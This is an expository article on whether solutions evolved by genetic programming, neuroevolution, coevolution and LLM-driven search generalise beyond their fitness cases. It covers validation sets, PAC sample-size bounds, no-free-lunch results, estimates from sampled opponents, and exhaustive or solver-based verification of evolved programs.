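# Do evolved solutions work beyond the cases they were selected on? Generalisation in genetic programming, neuroevolution and coevolution

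## What it means for an evolved solution to generalise

Evolutionary search finds programs, formulas and neural networks by scoring many candidates on a limited set of cases, keeping the better ones, making altered copies of them and repeating. After enough rounds, the best candidate may get every case right. But the people who run the search usually care about other cases, such as next month's data, a bigger timetable, a robot on real ground, or an opponent that did not exist during the search.

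A solution generalises when it performs well on unseen cases from the same source as the cases used in the search. It transfers when it performs well on cases from a different source, such as larger problems or the physical world. Overfitting occurs when performance improves on the cases used in the search but stays the same or declines on other cases.

### The evolutionary loop

*Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) describes the basic loop, which begins with a population of random candidates. The computer runs each candidate on the fitness cases (the inputs, problem instances or starting conditions used for scoring) and turns the results into a number, the candidate's fitness. High scorers become parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation changes part of one at random. The offspring replace members of the old population, and the scoring starts again.

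In genetic programming (GP), the candidates are programs or formulas. Standard GP stores each one as a tree. For (x × y) − (x + 2), the minus sign is at the top, and the multiplication and addition are on the branches below. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. Neuroevolution applies the same loop to the weights or structure of neural networks. NEAT, a well-known neuroevolution method, varies which nodes a network has and how they connect.

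In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other things that are evolving too, such as opponents, partners or test cases. A game-playing program scores highly if it beats the current population, but the next generation's opponents will be different, so the same score can reflect different levels of skill in different generations. Populations can even cycle through strategies without getting better overall.

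In LLM-driven evolution, a large language model performs the variation step by writing the new candidates. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from FunSearch, which helped establish the pairing of a language model with an automatic evaluator, to AlphaEvolve, which works on programs with several components. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) gives a small, fully described example, in which a language model wrote control programs for six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Each search ran for ten generations of fifty candidate slots. After the first generation, 20% of the slots went to fresh programs, 40% to edits of an existing program and 40% to mixtures of several. A table of the ten best programs carried over between generations.

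Some recent systems combine the two changes. In *Janus* (2026), where the real evaluation is resource-intensive, a language model also writes less demanding stand-in evaluators, which evolve alongside the algorithms they score. The system uses results from the real evaluation to calibrate the stand-ins and choose which to keep.

### Two programs with the same score

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. The fitness cases are ten short lists of positive whole numbers, each with its correct answer, and fitness is the share of the ten that a program gets right.

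One program finds the largest number in any list by taking the first number as its best so far and replacing it whenever it meets a larger one. Another program stores the ten lists and their answers. It returns the stored answer if the input matches one of those lists, and 0 otherwise. Both programs give the correct answer for all ten lists.

No scoring formula that depends only on outputs can separate the two programs, because they return identical outputs on every fitness case. Selection therefore does not favour the program that computes the rule. In his 1999 doctoral thesis on this problem, Kuscu distinguished memorisation, which works like a look-up table, from compression, which restates the known cases more compactly, and both from generalisation, which he defined as accuracy on unseen cases. Compression is easier than memorisation to mistake for understanding. If the largest number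 had been second in all ten lists, "return the second number" would also have scored ten out of ten, and it is a shorter program than the correct one.

One possible remedy is to prefer smaller programs. The look-up program is long and the rule is short, so here that preference would pick the right one. Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues tested this on real classification data in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* (2006), choosing the smaller of two programs whenever their errors were equal. On the breast-cancer data, the trees shrank from an average of 83 nodes to 22. Error on new data changed by half a percentage point or less on that set and on data about contraception, credit and diabetes. The smaller programs were easier to read and took less computation to run, but preferring them was not a substitute for testing on new cases.

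### How the question arose

Gagné and colleagues recall that early GP researchers used a single data set and reported results on the same data they had used to calculate fitness. They thought this defensible at the time, since the problems were toys meant to show that the method could work at all. One of those problems was the artificial ant, in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. Kuscu (1998) reported in *Promoting Generalisation of Learned Behaviours in Genetic Programming* that evolved solutions to this problem were brittle.

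The same researcher, now spelling his name Kushchu, reviewed the scattered work in *Genetic programming and evolutionary generalization* (2002). He divided GP problems into those where programs learn from a data set and those where they learn by acting in an environment, described the brittleness that others had found, and called for remedies that would work across experimental set-ups. Gagné and colleagues cite him among those who argued for testing solutions in unfamiliar situations. Four years after his review, they complained that evolutionary computation still lagged behind the rest of machine learning on this point.

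### Training, validation and held-out sets

GP's remedy, borrowed from machine learning, is to divide the available cases into three sets. The training set supplies the fitness cases. The researcher uses the validation set to choose among the evolved programs or to decide when to stop, but not to calculate fitness. The held-out set, which most papers call the test set, plays no part in evolving or choosing anything. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) recommends this three-way division for modelling data with GP.

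Two sets are kept apart from the fitness cases because a set that has been used to choose a winner is no longer a fair test of that winner. Suppose 1,000 programs answer ten yes-or-no cases by guessing at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. The top scorer will therefore quite likely have a perfect record, yet it will be right only about half the time on new cases. The ten cases are a fair test of any single program, but the winner's score on them is biased upward because it was chosen for that score.

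Real data show the same effect in a milder form. Gagné and colleagues set aside a third of the training data as a validation set. In every generation, they took the programs that no other program beat on both size and accuracy, tested only those on the validation set, and kept the one with the lowest error there. They limited the number tested so that fewer winners would do well by chance. The table gives the winners' average error over 100 runs.

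| Data | Error on the validation set | Error on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| German credit | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Radar signals | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Diabetes | 22.9% | 25.2% |

Neither the validation set nor the held-out set contributed to the fitness scores, and both were random portions of the same data. The main difference is that the winner was chosen on the validation set, which gives the lower error every time. Using a validation set did not produce more accurate programs. Held-out error stayed close to that of ordinary GP and was slightly higher on the contraception data (32.5% against 31.2%), perhaps because evolution had a third less data.

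If a researcher adjusts a method in response to its held-out scores and runs it again, the held-out set becomes a validation set and loses its value as an independent test. Farmer guarded against this by scoring the winners only after each search had finished. He scored them on 100 starting conditions, none of which were among the ten used for fitness or the other 100 he had already inspected in a pilot.

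In LLM-driven evolution, test cases can also leak more directly, because a language model that can read the evaluator's code may find them there. Ai and colleagues warn that a search that sees fixed test cases can fit them instead of the task. Their system keeps the evaluator private and returns only whether a program is valid, its score and summary measures. This stops the model from copying answers, but the search can still overfit more slowly, because every returned score influences which programs survive.

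### Four tests of increasing difficulty

"Unseen" can mean several things, and a third program for the list task helps to separate them. It is the same as the correct program, except that it starts with 0 as its best so far. This error makes no difference on lists of positive numbers, so the program also passes all ten fitness cases.

| Input list | Correct program | Look-up program | Program that starts at 0 |
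|---|---|---|---|
| A fitness case: 4, 9, 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A new list of the same kind: 6, 3, 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A longer list: 5, 12, 7, 3, 20, 1, 9, 14 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A list of negative numbers: −4, −9, −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The easiest test uses new cases from the same source, which the look-up program fails immediately. Farmer's experiment used this kind of test, with mixed results. On four of the six tasks, the winners' held-out scores rose between the first and last generations in all ten searches. In the moon-landing task, the median rose from −39 to 214, above the target of 200. In pole balancing, scores were at the maximum from the start. In Acrobot, where a program must swing up a jointed pendulum, the search scores rose, but held-out scores fell in six of the ten searches, with a median change of −6.4. Ten searches are too few to establish a real decline (ten coin tosses would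 split at least that unevenly about three times in four), but the rise in search scores clearly did not carry over to new cases.

Generalising to larger problems is harder. Evolution has to score thousands of candidates, so it is usually run on small instances. A program can come to depend on the size of those instances without its score showing it. For example, a program that reads only the first five numbers in a list can still get a perfect score if no list is longer than five.

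A different distribution contains different kinds of case, and the program that starts at 0 fails on them. *Evolving Shepherding Behavior with Genetic Programming Algorithms* (2016) gives an early example, in which one evolved program for simulated sheepdogs was drastically overfitted. Starting the sheep in random positions led to more general programs. An evolved program for three dogs remained reasonably effective when the experimenters altered the environment, and was about as adaptable as one written by hand. Ten years later, such tests are still easy to leave out. In Farmer's moon-landing task, the wind was off in both the search and the held-out episodes, so the gain there doesn't show whether the program can land in wind, and he doesn't claim that it can.

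In the hardest test, an adversary chooses the cases and may study the program to find the input on which it does worst, as an opponent does in a game or an attacker does with software. A single list of negative numbers defeats the program that starts at 0. Even the correct program can fail if the rules allow an empty list, because it has no first number to start from. Coevolution can build an adversary into the search by evolving the test cases, but an evolved adversary finds only the weaknesses that its own search reaches.

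The order of the tests is a rough guide, since passing one does not always mean passing another. The program that starts at 0 works on longer lists but fails on negative ones, while the program that reads only five numbers works on negative lists but fails on longer ones. Only passing the adversary's test implies passing the others, provided the adversary can choose any case the other tests would use.

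### Average and worst-case scores

The first three tests usually end in an average score, the mean result over cases drawn from some source. The adversary's test concerns the worst-case score, the lowest result on any case the rules allow. How often each kind of case turns up affects the average but not the worst-case score, which depends only on which cases are allowed.

A program's average and worst-case scores can be very different. On lists of five numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the program that starts at 0 fails only when all five are negative. This happens once in 32 lists, so its average score is about 97%. On lists of ten numbers, it fails once in 1,024 lists and its average score rises to 99.9%. Its worst-case score is zero for both lengths. About nine times in ten, a held-out set of 100 random ten-number lists would include no list that exposes the fault.

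Fitness in evolutionary search is very often an average, and so are most held-out results. Farmer's target for pole balancing, for example, was a mean of 475 steps out of a possible 500. A controller could reach it by balancing the pole for the full time in 95 episodes out of 100 and dropping it almost at once in the other five. That standard is reasonable for a simulated pole, but an average is the wrong measure for a program that has to face an opponent, or one for which a single failure is serious. Testing on more random cases estimates the average more precisely, and sampling theory can be used to calculate how precisely, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum performance in the worst case unless the cases happen to include every allowed input.

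## What a finite set of cases can guarantee

A program that passes all its fitness cases may still fail on others. The likelihood of this depends on the number of cases and on how many different programs the search could have returned. The standard calculation assumes that the fitness cases are independent random draws from the same source as the cases the program will later be run on. A program's true error is the share of cases from that source on which it fails.

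### The sample-size bound

If a program is written before the cases are drawn and its true error is above e, it passes a single random case with a probability below 1 − e, and n independent cases with a probability below (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.05 and ten cases, this limit is about 60%, so a program that fails one case in twenty can pass all ten more often than not.

Evolution picks its winner after scoring, so the calculation has to cover every program that it might have picked. Let H be the set of all candidate programs and |H| the number of them. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any program in H has a true error above e and still passes all n cases is therefore at most:

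|H|(1 − e)ⁿ

If this comes to 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance of drawing a set of cases on which every program with a perfect score has a true error of e or less. This holds however the search found its winner. The 1% is the chance of drawing a misleading set of cases, not the chance that a particular program with a perfect score has a true error above e. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, following work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Here "probably" means with at least 99% probability, and "approximately" means with an error of at most 5%.

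Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), (ln|H| + ln(1/d))/e cases are enough to keep the chance of failure to at most d. If H is the set of all 100-bit programs, |H| is 2¹⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 69.3. With e = 0.05 and d = 0.01, the formula gives (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,480 cases. For one program fixed before the cases are drawn, |H| is 1 and ln|H| is 0, so 93 cases are enough at the same e and d.

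| Programs covered by the guarantee | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One program fixed in advance | 93 |
| All programs of 20 bits | 370 |
| All programs of 100 bits | 1,479 |
| All programs of 1,000 bits | 13,956 |

### Fresh tests and short programs

Choosing the winner by its score on the same cases raises the number of cases needed from 93 to 1,479. A fresh test avoids most of this increase, because the winner is a single fixed program once the search has ended. If it passes all 93 new cases, that supports the same guarantee as passing 1,479 fitness cases, whatever the program's length. Testing ten finalists on the same new cases raises the requirement only to 139, if the researcher fixes all ten before the test. If the researcher uses the results to evolve more programs, the cases are no longer fresh.

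The same formula gives a reason to prefer short programs. There are fewer of them, so there are fewer chances for one to pass by luck. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and adds about 14 cases to the requirement. A researcher can use this by dividing the 1% failure chance among the possible lengths before starting, for example by allowing 0.01% for each length from 1 to 100 bits. A 20-bit winner then needs 462 cases and a 100-bit winner needs 1,571.

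The researcher also has to fix the programming language in advance, since a language designed afterwards could encode any program in very few bits. Researchers also use measures of complexity other than length in bits for formulas. The calculation only concerns how much a perfect score guarantees, and a longer program may be just as accurate. That fits the experiments by Gagné and colleagues, in which much smaller trees had about the same held-out error as larger ones.

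### Why the bound can be loose

Suppose the target is a conjunction of 100 yes-or-no variables, which is true only when all 100 are true, and each candidate is a conjunction of some or all of them. Each candidate takes 100 bits to describe, one per variable to show whether it appears, so the general formula gives 1,479 cases. But if all inputs are equally likely, most of these candidates have a very small error.

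A candidate containing i of the 100 variables is wrong only when all of its own variables are true and at least one of the others is false. That happens on 2¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ − 1 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) takes this count from earlier work on the same problem. With five variables, the error is about 3%. Only candidates with four variables or fewer have an error above 5%, and there are about 4.1 million of those out of 10³⁰ candidates. Adding up their actual chances of passing shows that 307 cases are enough.

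The general formula is loose for other reasons too. Many programs compute the same function and so pass or fail together, but the sum counts each one separately. The formula also treats every bad program as having an error only just above e, although a program that is wrong half the time will almost certainly fail within a few cases. In *Generalisation in genetic programming*, Langdon (2011) reported that GP can evolve large general solutions from a tiny fraction of the possible tests, and that a single test may be enough. A single test can be enough when nearly every wrong program the search might produce fails it.

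The bound cannot be tightened by counting only the programs that the search scored, because scores on the selection cases influence which programs come later. For a run of 50 generations with 1,000 programs each, the formula would then wrongly give 309 cases, based on 50,000 scored programs. A search that can read the inputs could store 309 yes-or-no answers in a look-up table, change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. It would reach a perfect score after about 310 evaluations without learning anything about new cases.

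### No free lunch

The bound applies only if some program in H passes the cases. The calculation doesn't show that one will, and David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning explains why no method can guarantee this for every problem.

A rule gives a yes or no answer for each of eight possible inputs. A learner has the answers for six of them and must predict the other two. There are four ways to fill in the missing answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner, including one that ignores the six known answers, averages 50% on the unseen inputs. The same holds for any number of inputs, as long as every possible rule is equally likely and accuracy is measured only on unseen inputs.

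The theorem implies that data cannot justify a prediction about unseen cases without some assumption about which rules are likely. The online guide *No Free Lunch Theorems* says that success depends on how well the learner's assumptions match the actual probabilities. The theorem does not imply that all methods work equally well on the problems people care about, because almost all of the rules it averages over have no pattern, and few people would try to learn such rules.

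It doesn't contradict the sample-size bound either. If the rule were chosen at random from all possible rules, the chance that at least one 100-bit program would match it on 1,479 different inputs would be at most 1 in 2¹³⁷⁹. The bound would still be true, but almost certainly no program that short would pass. If a short program does pass that many cases, this is strong evidence that the rule has a pattern.

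Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. All search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems, so better performance on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on the rest. The theorem covers finite search spaces and algorithms that never try the same point twice.

### When coevolution has a free lunch

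Wolpert and Macready found an exception in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, which analyses self-play, where training games produce one champion who then faces an opponent. They scored the champion by its worst payoff over all the replies the opponent could make. On this measure, some algorithms do better than others even when averaged over all possible games.

The smallest example has two moves, A and B. The opponent has two replies to each move, and every payoff is either ½ or 1. Suppose both moves have been tried in training against the second reply, and A earned ½ while B earned 1. Four possible games are consistent with those results.

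| A's payoff against the first reply | B's payoff against the first reply | A's worst payoff | B's worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

A's worst payoff is certain to be ½, while B's worst payoff averages ¾, so an algorithm that chooses B after these results does better on average than one that chooses A. One bad result is enough to show that a move has a poor worst case, but one good result doesn't show that its worst case is good.

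The exception depends on what determines the score. In the original theorem, an algorithm's score depends only on the payoffs it has already sampled, whereas in self-play a chosen champion is scored, and its score also depends on replies not tried in training. Wolpert and Macready show that the no-free-lunch result still holds where there is no champion, as in typical biological coevolution.

They also compared trying every reply to a single move with trying one reply to each of several moves, using the same number of training games. With ten moves, ten replies to each and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average worst payoff of 0.123 for the first method, 0.100 for the second and 0.091 for choosing a move with no training. The advantage of testing one move thoroughly is small. The proof compares averages, and it is easy to construct a game in which the algorithm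 with the better average loses, although the paper's introduction describes some algorithms as superior on all problems.

This works even when the opponent is imperfect. In the two-move example, the gap between the good and bad choices stays at ¼ when the opponent knows only three-quarters, half or a quarter of the payoffs. Service and Tauritz, in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, later found another case of free lunches, which depends on the solution concept (the definition of what counts as a solution).

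### Proofs about genetic programming

None of these results shows that evolution will find a good program in a reasonable time. Proofs of this exist only for very simple versions of GP and very simple targets.

*PAC Learning and Genetic Programming* (Kötzing, Neumann and Spöhel, 2011) studies formulas that add or subtract each of m inputs. The task is to find the right sign for each input. Every input is 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely. The algorithm starts with random signs and flips one at a time. After each flip, it draws a new random sample of inputs and keeps the flip if it does not increase the total error on that sample.

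The sample has to be fairly large because each flip has a small effect. A flipped sign changes the output only when its input is 1, which happens in half the sample. When it does, the error rises or falls by the same amount, and a helpful flip may lower the error only slightly more often than it raises it. This advantage is of the order of 1/√m, and detecting it takes about m observations. Kötzing and colleagues use samples proportional to m log m so that mistakes remain rare throughout the run.

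They proved that, with samples of that size, the algorithm finds every sign in an expected number of steps at most proportional to m². The last wrong signs are slow to remove because wrong signs of opposite kinds partly cancel each other out. Reaching an average error of δ takes on the order of m log m + m²/δ² steps. After about m log m steps, the average error is at most on the order of √(m/log m), a modest improvement on a random starting formula, whose error is on the order of √m.

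The result is a PAC guarantee, but the algorithm differs greatly from ordinary GP. It keeps a single formula, has no crossover, and searches only among formulas of the right form. It also draws new cases at every step, so it has no fixed set to overfit. It uses on the order of m³ log m cases in total, although someone who could choose the inputs could determine all the signs from only m cases, each with a single 1.

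Work on conjunctions is closer to the usual situation because some of its searches use one fixed set of cases. According to Dang and colleagues, Mambrini and Oliveto began this work with a GP system that keeps one program tree and changes it by small mutations. The tree can contain only AND and the m variables in the target. If the fitness cases are a random sample whose size is polynomial in m, the expected time to fit them all grows only as log m. Lissovoi and Oliveto, in *On the Time and Space Complexity of Genetic Programming for Evolving Boolean Conjunctions*, extended the analysis to mutations that make several changes at once and added a guarantee that the resulting programs generalise.

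The search is so fast because it can stop well before it finds the target. Suppose there are 100 variables and 1,000 random fitness cases. A conjunction of any 17 variables is true on about one input in 131,000, so it is almost certain to be false on all 1,000 cases. The target, which is the conjunction of all 100 variables, is almost certain to be false on all of them too. The short conjunction therefore gets a perfect score and is right on more than 99.999% of random inputs, even though it leaves out 83 variables. The guarantee of low average error holds, but in large part because the target is false almost everywhere. On inputs with most of the variables true, the program could be wrong very often.

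Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. *Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) allowed more operations than the target needs. *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023), by the same researchers, showed that a simple GP system can reach an arbitrarily small error on conjunctions and disjunctions even when its instructions can express any yes-or-no function.

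In 2026, Dang and colleagues proved the first results of this kind for Cartesian GP, which represents programs as circuits instead of trees. Their theorems assume that the fitness cases include every possible input, so there are no unseen cases and the results only concern how long the search takes. For conjunctions, the expected time is polynomial in the number of variables and gates, and the proven upper bound is lower if the search accepts changes that leave the score the same. In their experiments with incomplete sets of cases, the search needed fewer evaluations and the programs still generalised well, but there is no proof for that setting yet.

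The same paper has a negative result for exclusive-or, which is true when an odd number of variables are true. A circuit that leaves out even one variable is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so the score gives the search no guidance. Dang and colleagues proved that their algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time, even with every possible case available.

### Average results against a distribution of opponents

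In coevolution, the cases are opponents, and they change between generations. In *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiño and Yao define generalisation in a way that doesn't depend on which opponents are in the population. They fix a probability distribution over opponents and define a strategy's generalisation performance as its expected result against an opponent drawn from that distribution. If all opponents are equally likely, this is the average result against all possible strategies.

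There are usually too many strategies to play them all, so Chong and colleagues estimate the average from N random opponents. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, the variance of a single result is at most R²/4, which occurs when half the results are at each extreme. The variance of an average over N independent opponents is therefore at most R²/(4N). Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by e or more, where e is the error as a share of the score range, to:

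1/(4Ne²)

With 2,000 opponents and e = 0.05, this comes to 1/20, so there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is off by five percentage points or more. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible strategies, so 2,000 opponents are enough for a large game as well as a small one.

Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for any independent results within a fixed range, gives a much smaller limit of 2exp(−2Ne²), or about 0.009% for the same 2,000 opponents. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues called the Chebyshev bounds "unnecessarily loose" and replaced them with a normal approximation, which relies on averages of many results following a bell curve.

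| Method | Opponents needed for e = 0.05 and a 5% failure chance |
|---|---|
| Chebyshev's inequality | 2,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 738 |
| Normal approximation, largest possible variance | 385 |

The normal approximation needs the fewest opponents, but it isn't exact. The follow-up cautiously estimates how far the approximation's probabilities could be off. For ten example strategies and 2,000 opponents, these estimates range from about 2 to 5 percentage points, which matters when the intended failure chance is only 5%. The researchers judged 2,000 opponents a reasonable compromise between accuracy and computing time.

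Chong and colleagues checked the original bound on a game small enough to calculate the true averages. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the three-choice version, players can also cooperate partially. A strategy specifies a first move and a response to each of the nine combinations of the two players' previous moves, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, strategies. With four choices there would be more than 17 billion.

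They picked 4,000 strategies at random, calculated each one's true average against all 59,049, and compared it with estimates from samples of 10 to 10,000 opponents, using 50 samples of each size. Large errors were less common than the Chebyshev bound allowed, whether the score was the share of games won or the average payoff. The estimates of average payoff were usually more accurate, because payoffs tend to cluster, whereas each game is either won or not.

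Very small samples could still be misleading. One strategy got the same result against all ten opponents in a sample, although the true variance of its results implies that it would have got the other result against about 15% of all opponents.

These guarantees apply to a strategy chosen independently of the test opponents. If a researcher tests 1,000 strategies on the same 2,000 opponents and reports the best score, Hoeffding's limit on the chance of a large error rises from 0.009% to about 9%. The 9% limit holds only if all 1,000 strategies were fixed before the opponents were drawn. Neither figure applies if evolution has used those opponents to decide which strategies survive. The follow-up uses such estimates as fitness scores and draws new opponents in every generation, but the final winner still needs a separate sample for an unbiased score.

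Bounding the true error of programs that fail some of their fitness cases also takes many cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 14,800 cases for a 99% chance that no 100-bit program has a true error more than five percentage points above its error on the fitness cases. This is ten times as many as for a program with a perfect score.

Even a perfectly accurate average doesn't show how a strategy would do against its most difficult opponent. If only one of the 59,049 strategies can beat it, a random sample of 2,000 opponents has about a 3% chance of including that one.

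## Proofs and exhaustive checks of evolved programs

A random sample of inputs can miss the only one on which a program fails, just as a random sample of opponents can miss the only one that beats a strategy. Some programs can be checked without sampling. If there are few allowed inputs, a computer can try them all. If there are too many, a mathematical argument may show that a smaller set is enough, or a solver may prove the program correct without running it. All three methods either show that the program works on every allowed input or find one on which it fails.

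Trying every input soon becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A program that takes 20 yes-or-no values has about a million possible inputs, which a computer can check in moments. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion per second.

### Sorting networks and the zero-one principle

A comparator takes the values on two channels and swaps them if the larger one comes first. A comparator network applies a fixed sequence of comparators to n channels, and it is a sorting network if its output is in ascending order for every possible input. Evolution can handle comparator networks easily because each candidate is a list of channel pairs. Danny Hillis used 16-channel networks in his well-known experiments on coevolving solutions with test cases.

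*An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) gives an example with four channels and five comparators: (1,2), (3,4), (2,4), (1,3) and (2,3). On the input 1010, the first comparator produces 0110 and the second produces 0101. The next two change nothing, and the last produces 0011, which is sorted.

One correct output doesn't show that the network always works. Only the order of the input numbers matters, although, as *Optimal Sorting Networks* (2013) points out, there seem to be infinitely many inputs to check because the channels can carry any whole numbers. That still leaves 16! possible orders for 16 different numbers, or about 20.9 trillion.

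The zero-one principle reduces this to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. It states that a comparator network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of numbers. If a network fails to sort some sequence of numbers, it leaves some number a ahead of a smaller number b. Replacing every input number larger than b with 1, and all the others with 0, never reverses the order of two values. Each comparator therefore outputs the zeros and ones that correspond to its original outputs, so the network leaves a 1 ahead of a 0 and fails on that sequence too.

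For instance, without its last comparator, the example network leaves the input 1, 3, 2, 4 unchanged. Replacing the numbers above 2 with 1 and the others with 0 gives 0101, which the network also leaves unchanged. Testing every binary input shows whether a network is correct, but not how often it fails on other inputs. The shortened network sorts 12 of the 16 binary inputs but only 8 of the 24 possible orders of four different numbers.

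### Why no smaller test set is enough

Binary inputs that are already sorted can be left out, because no comparator will change them. With n channels there are n + 1 of these, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 unsorted inputs, or 65,519 for 16 channels. Chung and Ravikumar (1990), in *Bounds on the size of test sets for sorting and related networks*, showed that this is the smallest complete test set, because for every unsorted binary input, some network sorts every input except that one.

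The theorem is easy to check by hand for three channels, because only four of the eight binary inputs are unsorted and two comparators are enough for each required network.

| Comparators, in order | Only binary input it fails to sort | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| (1,3), (1,2) | 010 | 010 |
| (2,3), (1,2) | 100 | 010 |
| (1,3), (2,3) | 101 | 101 |
| (1,2), (2,3) | 110 | 101 |

A test set that omits even one unsorted input will therefore accept some network that doesn't sort. Small test sets are still useful, because many faulty networks fail on many inputs and a few tests will expose them. But a network that fails on only one input can be very hard to catch. If a 16-channel network fails on one binary input, and that input has eight ones, the network still sorts all but one in 12,870 orders of 16 different numbers. A test on 1,000 random orders would miss the fault more than nine times in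 ten.

The complete test set roughly doubles in size with each extra channel, so a computer can run it easily for 16 channels but not for 64. Parberry's *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* proves that checking is co-NP complete even for networks with nearly the fewest possible layers of comparators. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can check all such networks in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

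### Checking a program with a solver

Most programs have no convenient counterpart to the zero-one principle, but a solver can sometimes check a program on infinitely many inputs at once. The user specifies which inputs are allowed (the precondition) and what must be true of the output (the postcondition). For a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers x and y, any whole numbers are allowed, and the output must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

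A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for an allowed input that breaks the postcondition. It reasons about the program's code and the rules of arithmetic without running the program. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program meets the specification. Otherwise, it can return a counterexample.

Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, illustrate this with the faulty program "if y ≥ x, return x, otherwise return y". The Z3 solver returns the counterexample x = −1, y = 0, for which the program gives −1 even though y is larger.

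Checking a program this way is much easier for a solver than writing one. To write a program that works for all inputs, the solver has to search through possible programs as well as possible inputs. According to Błądek and colleagues, solvers can usually write only very short programs directly. Their method uses evolution to propose programs and a solver to check them.

### Counterexample-driven genetic programming

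Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017) introduced the method in a shorter paper with the same title. The search begins with a specification and no tests, so it chooses the first parents at random. The solver checks programs from the first generation and returns inputs on which they fail, which become tests. In each later generation, the search scores every program on the current tests, as in ordinary GP, sends promising programs to the solver, and adds any new counterexamples to the tests. It stops when the solver proves a program correct or the run reaches its limit.

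A counterexample contains only an input, but a test also needs the correct output. In the later version of the method, the solver finds an output that satisfies the specification and then looks for a different one. If there is no other output, the first becomes the expected output. If there is one, a test with a fixed output could fail correct programs, so the solver has to check each program's output separately, which is slow. Some specifications also can't produce ordinary tests because they relate several outputs to each other, as in f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1. Błądek and colleagues left such problems out of their experiments.

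The 2017 experiments covered 12 small tasks with whole numbers, such as finding the median of three numbers or deciding whether four are in ascending order. For comparison, Krawiec and colleagues ran a version that added random inputs between −100 and 100 instead of counterexamples. The solver had to prove the final program correct in both versions.

Random tests did almost as well as counterexamples when both versions used lexicase selection (choosing parents by filtering candidates through the tests one at a time in random order) and the only limit was on the number of programs scored. Both versions succeeded in every run on ten of the tasks, but the random version was much slower. On the task of recognising an arithmetic series of three numbers, runs averaged more than 18 hours with random tests and 38 seconds with counterexamples.

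The researchers then gave both versions the same amount of time, from about two and a half minutes to half an hour depending on the task. The table shows some of the results over 30 runs. In this version of the counterexample method, the solver checked every program.

| Task | Success with counterexamples | Success with random tests | Average tests at end, counterexamples | Average tests at end, random |
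|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three numbers | 100% | 97% | 289 | 1,087 |
| Largest of four numbers | 100% | 90% | 674 | 1,075 |
| Count the positive numbers among three | 100% | 67% | 305 | 1,041 |
| Are four numbers in order? | 100% | 3% | 521 | 1,000 |
| Do three numbers form an arithmetic series? | 100% | 0% | 262 | 1,027 |
| Sum of four numbers | 0% | 0% | 4,045 | 1,000 |

The largest differences are on the yes-or-no tasks, probably because random tests can contain very few cases where the answer is "yes". For example, only about one in 400 random triples of integers between −100 and 100 forms an arithmetic series, so a program that always answers "no" fails only two or three of a thousand random tests. The solver can immediately find a case that the program gets wrong.

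Neither version solved the sum of four numbers or a search task with five inputs in the time allowed. Without the time limit, one variant of the counterexample method solved the sum in every run, but its runs averaged about 14 hours. The guarantee applies to any program the search returns, but doesn't ensure that the search will return one.

### Which programs to check

A program that fails a known test can't be correct, but sending only programs with perfect scores to the solver can stall the search for many generations. If no program passes one difficult test, no program is checked and no new tests are added. Błądek and colleagues tried several thresholds on 16 whole-number tasks and 13 text tasks, with 25 runs of up to an hour each. Checking every program that passed at least 75% of the current tests generally gave the best results.

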